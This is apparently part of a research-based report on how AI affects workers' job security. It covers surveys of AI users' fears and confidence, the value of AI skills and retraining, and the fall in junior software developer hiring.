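When AI takes over mentally demanding work, workers' job security depends on how hard the results are to check. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) models AI that carries out several steps in a row, so that a worker needs only the skill to verify the final result. If a test can show whether a program works, many people can verify it, and an experienced engineer loses her advantage. But if the test misses subtle faults that only an expert would notice, her skill stays valuable even though she writes almost no code.

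EIG's *The Last Ten Per Cent* argues that better automation can make a worker's remaining tasks more valuable as long as the firm still needs a person for some step. If an analyst's job has ten equal tasks and AI does nine, she can spend all day on the tenth and handle up to ten times as many reports. But if the firm doesn't need more reports, it needs only one analyst instead of ten. Once the firm can credibly automate the last task too, the effect on her pay is hard to predict.

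Beginners have less of this protection, even in the most demanding occupations, because employers usually give them tasks that are easy to hand over and check. Anthropic used the government's monthly household survey to count how many people aged 22 to 25 started new jobs. Since ChatGPT's release, they have entered the most exposed occupations at a rate about 14 percent lower than in 2022. The fall was only just statistically significant, and workers over 25 showed no such fall. Some of the young people may have stayed in their old jobs or gone back to college.

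AI also takes on new tasks faster than the scores are updated. Eloundou and colleagues rated authorising drug refills as a task a language model alone could speed up, but Anthropic had not observed anyone using Claude for it. Doctronic's AI has been renewing prescriptions in Utah since January 2026. A doctor relying on Anthropic's usage data would have thought that part of the job was safe.

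## Does learning to work with AI make a worker safer?

Learning to use AI is an obvious way for workers to protect themselves as it keeps taking on new tasks. Five of the eight IT workers Ghosh and colleagues interviewed expected that they would have to keep learning to stay employed. Several large surveys have conflicting results on whether people who use AI more feel safer in their jobs. There is much less evidence on whether they keep their jobs longer.

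### Do frequent users feel safer?

Gallup's panel of employed Americans suggests that frequent AI users feel less safe than occasional users. Makridis compared people who used AI daily or several times a week with people who used it a few times a month or year, in four waves between 2023 and early 2026. In most waves, the frequent users were more than twice as likely to acutely fear that technology would eliminate their job within five years. The gap was widest in 2024, at 6.7 percentage points. Few workers in either group had this fear. Usually, only 3 to 4 percent of all workers thought it very likely that they would lose their job to technology.

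*AI powers into the workplace*, by Hayes and Northup of the payroll company ADP, found that the more often people used AI, the more likely they were to say with confidence that their job was safe from elimination. Young workers were less optimistic, even if they used AI often. The survey covered more than 39,000 workers in 36 markets, according to HCAMag's *AI adoption key to job security*, and confidence was rare everywhere. Only 22 percent of workers worldwide strongly agreed that their job was safe, according to ADP's *Only one in four UK workers feel confident their job is safe* (2026).

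Boston Fed economists asked workers who had some contact with AI whether it made them feel more productive, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). They then estimated how many people in each group worried about losing their job to AI, after allowing for income, industry, age, education and other differences. Worry rose and then fell as workers' agreement increased.

| "I feel more productive since the introduction of AI" | Share of sample | Worried about losing their job to AI | Facing new, unmanageable expectations |
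|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly disagree | 47% | 6.4% | 2% |
| Neutral | 21% | 21.2% | 19% |
| Strongly agree | 6% | 6.1% | 9% |

The remaining quarter of the sample gave one of the two answers in between. The Boston Fed economists think that AI hardly fits the first group's work, and that the neutral group uses it without much benefit and feels left behind. They think the last group has used it in ways that help their employers. That group was also the most likely to plan to ask for a raise because of AI, at 14 percent, compared with 3 percent of the neutral group.

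The low level of worry among workers with the biggest gains from AI is the least certain part of the hump-shaped pattern. That group was 6 percent of a survey wave of about 1,300 people, or fewer than 80, and the 6.1 percent of them who were worried amount to at most five people. Anthropic's much larger interview study found nearly the reverse, with the users who reported the biggest gains in speed feeling the most threatened. That sample was self-selected, but together the two results make it hard to say that big gains from AI reassure people.

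In the survey by Hartley and colleagues, the risk workers expected also rose with AI use, by 3.2 points for every ten more hours a week. At that rate, someone who used AI for 25 hours a week would put the risk about six points higher than the median user, who used it for five.

Fearful and less fearful users differed most in whether they used AI for writing. Hartley and colleagues found that 48.5 percent of the less fearful half did, compared with 33.9 percent of the more fearful half. The more fearful half were more likely to use AI for technology design and programming, but only by six and four percentage points. Five in six of the more fearful users did no programming with AI, so programmers' fears explain only a small part of the pattern.

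### Confidence and fear can grow together

Much of the conflict would be explained if frequent use makes people more likely to have a strong opinion either way. SurveyMonkey (2026) and the broadcaster CNBC asked American workers whether AI had made them feel more or less secure in their current job.

| Use of AI at work | More secure | Less secure | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily | 27% | 22% | 51% |
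| Weekly | 10% | 25% | 65% |
| Monthly or less | 3% | 24% | 73% |
| Never | 4% | 10% | 86% |

Daily AI users were about seven times as likely as non-users to feel more secure because of AI, and also twice as likely to feel less secure. Counting only one of these groups would make it seem that AI simply reassures people or simply frightens them. ADP reported on people who were sure their job was safe and Gallup on people who were sure it was not, so both can be right about the same workforce.

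In the SurveyMonkey figures, the share of AI users who felt less secure barely changed with how often they used it, whereas Gallup found a large gap between frequent and occasional users. Gallup's measure counts the most frightened people, who may be more common among heavy users even when worry overall is equally common in both groups. An average like that of Hartley and colleagues would also rise if a minority of heavy users gave very high numbers.

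The comparison groups differ too. ADP's scale of AI use runs from non-users to daily users, and many non-users do manual work, some of it in poorer countries and on short contracts. Office workers may use AI more and have steadier jobs for reasons unrelated to AI. ADP also asked about losing a job for any reason.

The ADP and Boston results on productivity are compatible, although they seem to clash. In ADP's results, daily AI users were more confident than non-users, yet four times as likely to say that they were less productive than they could be. In Boston, people who felt more productive tended to be more confident. The two questions differ, since an analyst can work faster than she did last year and still believe that she ought to be getting more done.

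None of these results shows that using AI changes how safe people feel. Someone who already fears for her job may practise with AI to keep up. An employer can also cause both the AI use and the fear, for example by buying AI tools and announcing a reorganisation in the same month. Gallup found that 23 percent of employees in organisations that had adopted AI thought technology would probably eliminate their job within five years, compared with 18 percent of all employees. A company could test the effect by giving the tools to randomly chosen staff first and asking everyone the same questions a year later.

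### The difference a manager makes

How secure frequent AI users feel in their jobs seems to depend a lot on how their employer treats them. Makridis found that the link between frequent AI use and fear of job loss was 6.8 points smaller among workers who gave their employer the top rating for respect than among other workers. It was 11.1 points smaller among those who felt that the organisation cared about their wellbeing. These differences are large, given that about 19 percent of all workers in early 2026 thought they were somewhat or very likely to lose their job to technology. Good management made little difference among people who rarely used AI.

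Makridis followed the same people over time, so the result does not just reflect anxious people both fearing AI and feeling badly treated. It could still reflect news at work, since a team that hears about coming cuts may feel less respected and more afraid in the same week. Gallup also sells management advice, so this finding suits its business.

A considerate manager can also calm people without making their jobs safer. If a call centre's work falls by a third, it needs fewer agents, however respected they feel. Their confidence would be justified only if employers who treat staff well were also less likely to dismiss them, and the panel figures don't show whether they are.

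Fear of job loss affects workers whether or not it is justified. The same workers were 4.1 percentage points more likely to be actively looking for another job when they thought job loss was at least somewhat likely than when they felt safe. Their engagement and job satisfaction were also lower, and their burnout higher, by about a fifth of a standard deviation each, a modest change.

### Does fear make people learn?

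Some people respond to fear by learning, so insecurity may produce the skills and not the other way round. *AI Substitution Perception and Nurses' Active Learning Behavior* (Zheng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a March 2026 survey of 560 nurses at ten hospitals in Shandong, China. Nurses who more strongly expected AI to take over nursing work also reported more active learning, which means seeking out new knowledge and skills and using them on the job.

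Nurses who expected AI to take over more of their work felt less secure in their jobs. Among nurses with the same expectations about AI, those who felt less secure reported more learning. An estimated 53 percent of the total link between expectations and learning ran through job insecurity, based on multiplying these two associations. The link between insecurity and learning was stronger among nurses who were confident in their professional abilities.

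That 53 percent depends on the order of causes that the researchers assumed. The nurses answered all the questions at one time, and the same pattern would appear if courses on AI made nurses worried. The correlations are also suspiciously high. Insecurity and learning had a correlation of 0.88, where 1 would be a perfect match, and nurses who felt more capable also felt more insecure, with a correlation of 0.80. Many nurses may have given high or low marks to every question. Zheng and colleagues tested for this bias and judged that it was not serious, but they accept that the concepts may overlap.

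Nurses who had received AI training reported less active learning than those who had not, at 22.8 against 27.0 on a scale from 8 to 40. This fits poorly with the idea that AI training encourages further learning, but the difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for the nurses' other answers.

SurveyMonkey found that 32 percent of American workers had changed or rethought which skills to develop because of AI, as had 45 percent of those in education. But workers who learn new skills out of fear are safer only if employers value those skills.

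### What are AI skills worth?

Stephany, Teutloff and Leone (2026), in *AI Skills Improve Job Prospects*, cite research that found about 20 percent higher pay in job advertisements that ask for AI skills than in comparable ones. They explain that this doesn't prove the skills are worth 20 percent, because people who have them may be more motivated or have gone to better universities, and firms that want those skills may pay everyone more.

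Researchers ran an experiment with 1,725 people who had hired staff, most of them in Britain and the United States. Each saw pairs of invented CVs for an office assistant, a graphic designer or a software engineer, and chose which candidate to invite for an interview. The researchers randomly varied whether a CV mentioned AI skills and whether a certificate backed them up. Listing AI skills raised the chance of an invitation by 8 to 15 percentage points.

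AI skills also offset some or all of the disadvantage faced by applicants aged about 60 and those with less education, especially for office jobs. Office assistants without a degree gained up to 25 points from a university certificate in AI. That is encouraging for clerical workers, whom Manning and Aguirre rated among the least able to cope with displacement.

The gains were smaller for designers, whose recruiters were more sceptical about AI in creative work. Recruiters who often used AI themselves rewarded AI skills most. In most cases, a certificate added little if the applicant already claimed the skill.

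The experiment shows that AI skills help a person compete for an interview, but it can't show that they create an extra job. Recruiters had to choose one of two candidates, so anything that raised one candidate's chances lowered the other's. If both candidates list the same AI skills, the advantage should disappear. That could happen soon, because recruiters gave nearly as much credit to a line that anyone can add to a CV as to a certificate.

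The recruiters also had nothing at stake, because they were not going to work with the person they chose. No one tested whether the candidates could do what they claimed. Stephany and colleagues received funding from a Microsoft research institute, and Microsoft sells workplace AI tools, but the random assignment makes it unlikely that the funding biased the comparison between CVs.

Ordinary use of AI may be so easy to learn that it won't command higher pay for long. The OECD's *Preparing for the impact of AI on job quantity and skills needs*, a study of Japan, cites a survey of start-ups that make AI products. Only 10 percent said their users needed expert coding or data skills, 59 percent said users needed only general familiarity with computers, and the rest said users needed no special skills. Higher pay for people who build AI systems is therefore weak evidence of what an office worker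 would gain from a short course on using a chatbot.

### Does training help?

An employer that trains its staff gives them a way to move to other work when AI takes over their tasks. In OECD case studies of finance and manufacturing firms in 2022, 23 percent of firms said that AI had reduced jobs in the occupations it affected most. Most of those firms moved people to other work or waited for them to leave. A claims clerk who has learned to investigate fraud may find it easier to move to the fraud team than one who knows only how to enter claims.

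This effect should be clear in Japan, because large employers there tend to hire people into the company rather than for a particular job, and then rotate them. Among finance workers at Japanese companies that used AI, 12.9 percent knew someone in the company who had lost a job because of it, compared with 20.4 percent in the other countries surveyed. In manufacturing, the figures were almost the same, at 15.0 and 14.7 percent. The comparison is rough because the Japanese survey was two years later than the others.

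Japanese AI users whose companies offered training or financial support for working with AI were more likely to expect AI to create jobs than to destroy them. This finding is about workers' expectations, so it doesn't show that training made their jobs safer. Companies that pay for training may also be growing, which could explain their staff's optimism. Low-paid workers and those without regular contracts expected more job losses than gains, even though they said AI had improved their performance and working conditions.

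Economists at the New York Fed and elsewhere studied American government retraining programmes for people who had lost a job or were about to, from 2012 to 2023. They compared people who received training with similar people who received only job-search help. Training raised earnings for people from occupations highly exposed to AI, but by about a quarter less than for people from less exposed occupations.

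Exposed workers who trained for AI-intensive occupations gained 29 percent less than those who chose more general training. A payroll clerk may therefore do better to train as a medical assistant than to compete with graduates for AI-intensive work.

The gains came mostly from the later years, when employers were short of staff. Companies are hiring much less now, so a course finished in 2026 may bring a smaller benefit. People who sign up for training may also be more determined than those who don't, and adjusting for past earnings can't fully correct for that. Most participants were not highly paid, so the results are weak evidence about analysts or lawyers.

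### Software developers, from boom to bust

Software developers had almost every advantage that workers say protects them. They were scarce and well paid, did mentally demanding work, and had to keep learning because programming tools change every few years. They also adopted AI early. If continuous learning reliably protected workers, it should have protected developers.

In 2022, vacancies for software developers on the job site Indeed rose to more than twice their early-2020 level. No other field saw its vacancies double, though banking came close. By early 2025, developer vacancies were about a third below their early-2020 level, while vacancies for all jobs were 10 percent above theirs, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Software engineering job openings hit five-year low?*.

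Most of that fall is better explained by interest rates and overstaffing than by AI. The Pragmatic Engineer attributes it to the end of near-zero interest rates, which had let technology companies borrow and raise money cheaply. Indeed's economist Laura Ullrich also pointed to overstaffing after the pandemic, the trade publication CIO Dive reported. Nicholas Bergson-Shilcock, who runs a programme for programmers called the Recurse Center, told the newsletter Understanding AI that he thought interest rates had started the slump in late 2022 and that AI was part of the reason it had lasted.

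Accountants' work is also highly exposed to AI, yet vacancies for accountants rose 24 percent over the same five years. Exposure alone can't explain why one occupation shrank and the other grew. The software industry's dependence on low interest rates explains the difference better.

AI's abilities also improved too late to explain the first part of the slump. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that AI's score on a set of software engineering problems rose from 4.4 percent in 2023 to 71.7 percent in 2024. A company that cut its hiring in early 2023 may have expected AI to replace programmers, but it could not yet have seen AI do much of their work.

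### Where did the junior jobs go?

In the year after ChatGPT's release, vacancies for junior software developers fell by about 15 percent relative to senior ones, according to *Generative AI and the Redefinition of Entry-Level Software Work* (Westby, Modestino and Cheng, 2026). The study used a database of nearly all American online vacancies, counting jobs that asked for up to three years of experience as junior and those that asked for four or more as senior. The relative drop was smaller in other computing occupations, and there was none in mechanical engineering.

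Employers also raised the requirements for the junior jobs that remained. For the same job titles, they asked for more experience, problem solving, communication and attention to detail. They did not ask for more specialised AI skills, so a graduate who had spent the year learning to build AI models would not have met the new requirements any better.

Westby and colleagues argue that AI took over simple coding, testing and bug fixing, which companies used to give to beginners. Studies they cite found that AI helped less experienced programmers most. Even so, a company can need fewer juniors if AI lets one do the work of two.

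A slump could produce much of the same pattern. Employers raise their requirements when many people are looking for work, as Westby and colleagues point out. Large technology companies had just laid off thousands of experienced engineers. Mechanical engineers had not been through the same boom and bust, so they are a poor test of this explanation. The smaller drop in other computing jobs is better evidence of an AI effect, because many of those workers went through the same slump.

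Comparing jobs within the same company gives a clearer idea of the timing. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) compared young workers in more and less exposed occupations at the same firm in the same month, so that a general hiring freeze would affect both groups and cancel out. On this measure, the decline in exposed jobs became noticeable only in 2024 and reached about 16 percent by October 2025. The researchers attribute at least part of the earlier fall, and of the steep drop in young software developers, to other causes.

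Those figures cover all exposed occupations, not just software. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues left out technology firms and computer occupations, young workers in exposed jobs still fell behind. The technology bust therefore can't fully explain the overall gap, though it probably made developers' losses worse.

Entry-level hiring has stayed very low. The venture capital firm SignalFire found that 12 large technology companies, including Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, hired about 65 percent fewer new graduates and other entry-level staff than in 2019, according to Startup Fortune (2026). At young start-ups the fall was about 76 percent. Start-ups depend heavily on investors' money, which became scarcer when interest rates rose, but they can also organise their work around AI from the beginning. Because 2019 was before the pandemic boom, the end of that boom can't explain why hiring is now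 so far below its 2019 level.

### The recovery went to experienced developers

Demand for software developers has partly recovered. American software job postings rose by almost 15 percent between late February 2025 and June 2026, while postings for all jobs fell by 7 percent, according to Indeed Hiring Lab. The rise began around the time that Anthropic released Claude Code, an AI tool that can write and change programs with little supervision. Software postings were still 27.5 percent below their pre-pandemic level.

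The recovery extended beyond software. Between May 2022 and May 2026, job postings fell most in the occupations most exposed to AI, but in the last year of that period, those occupations generally recovered most. Cheaper software may have led companies to order more of it. The occupations where postings had fallen furthest may also have had the most room to recover. The Indeed economists warn that the timing doesn't prove that AI tools caused the recovery.

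Senior roles accounted for 71 percent of the increase in software postings between May 2025 and May 2026, and jobs with AI in their title accounted for 37 percent. Some postings belong to both groups. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 47 percent of software postings in April 2026 mentioned AI somewhere. Experienced developers who learned to work with AI therefore had more jobs to apply for than a year earlier.

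Young developers did not benefit in the same way. Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026) reported in October that their employment had fallen by 20 percent while job listings rose by 15 percent. The figures probably cover different periods, and employment reflects years of weak hiring, while listings change within weeks. But a recovery made up mostly of senior jobs would hardly help people without experience.

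This seems to contradict the CV experiment, in which AI skills helped software engineers more than the other applicants. The experiment compared two people applying for the same job, so it didn't measure how many such jobs existed. A graduate who can use AI well may beat one who can't and still face far fewer vacancies than graduates did in 2019. Westby and colleagues also studied skills for building AI, in an earlier period before most employers expected developers to use AI every day.

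Experience probably makes AI skills more valuable because someone has to notice when the AI is wrong. A developer who has repaired failing systems for ten years can learn a new coding tool in a few weeks, but learning the tool doesn't give a beginner that experience. Beginners may not get to practise with AI either. In the SurveyMonkey survey, 35 percent of workers thought junior staff should not be allowed to use it at all.

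The recovery may already have paused. *State of the tech job market* (Rachitsky, 2026) draws on data on openings at more than 9,000 technology companies and the careers of 124 million professionals. By November, demand for engineers had stalled, demand for designers was at a record low, and product managers, who decide what a company should build, were doing best. Employers wanted AI skills in every kind of role. Learning to use AI made a developer stand out from other applicants in 2023, but it may now only meet the minimum requirement.
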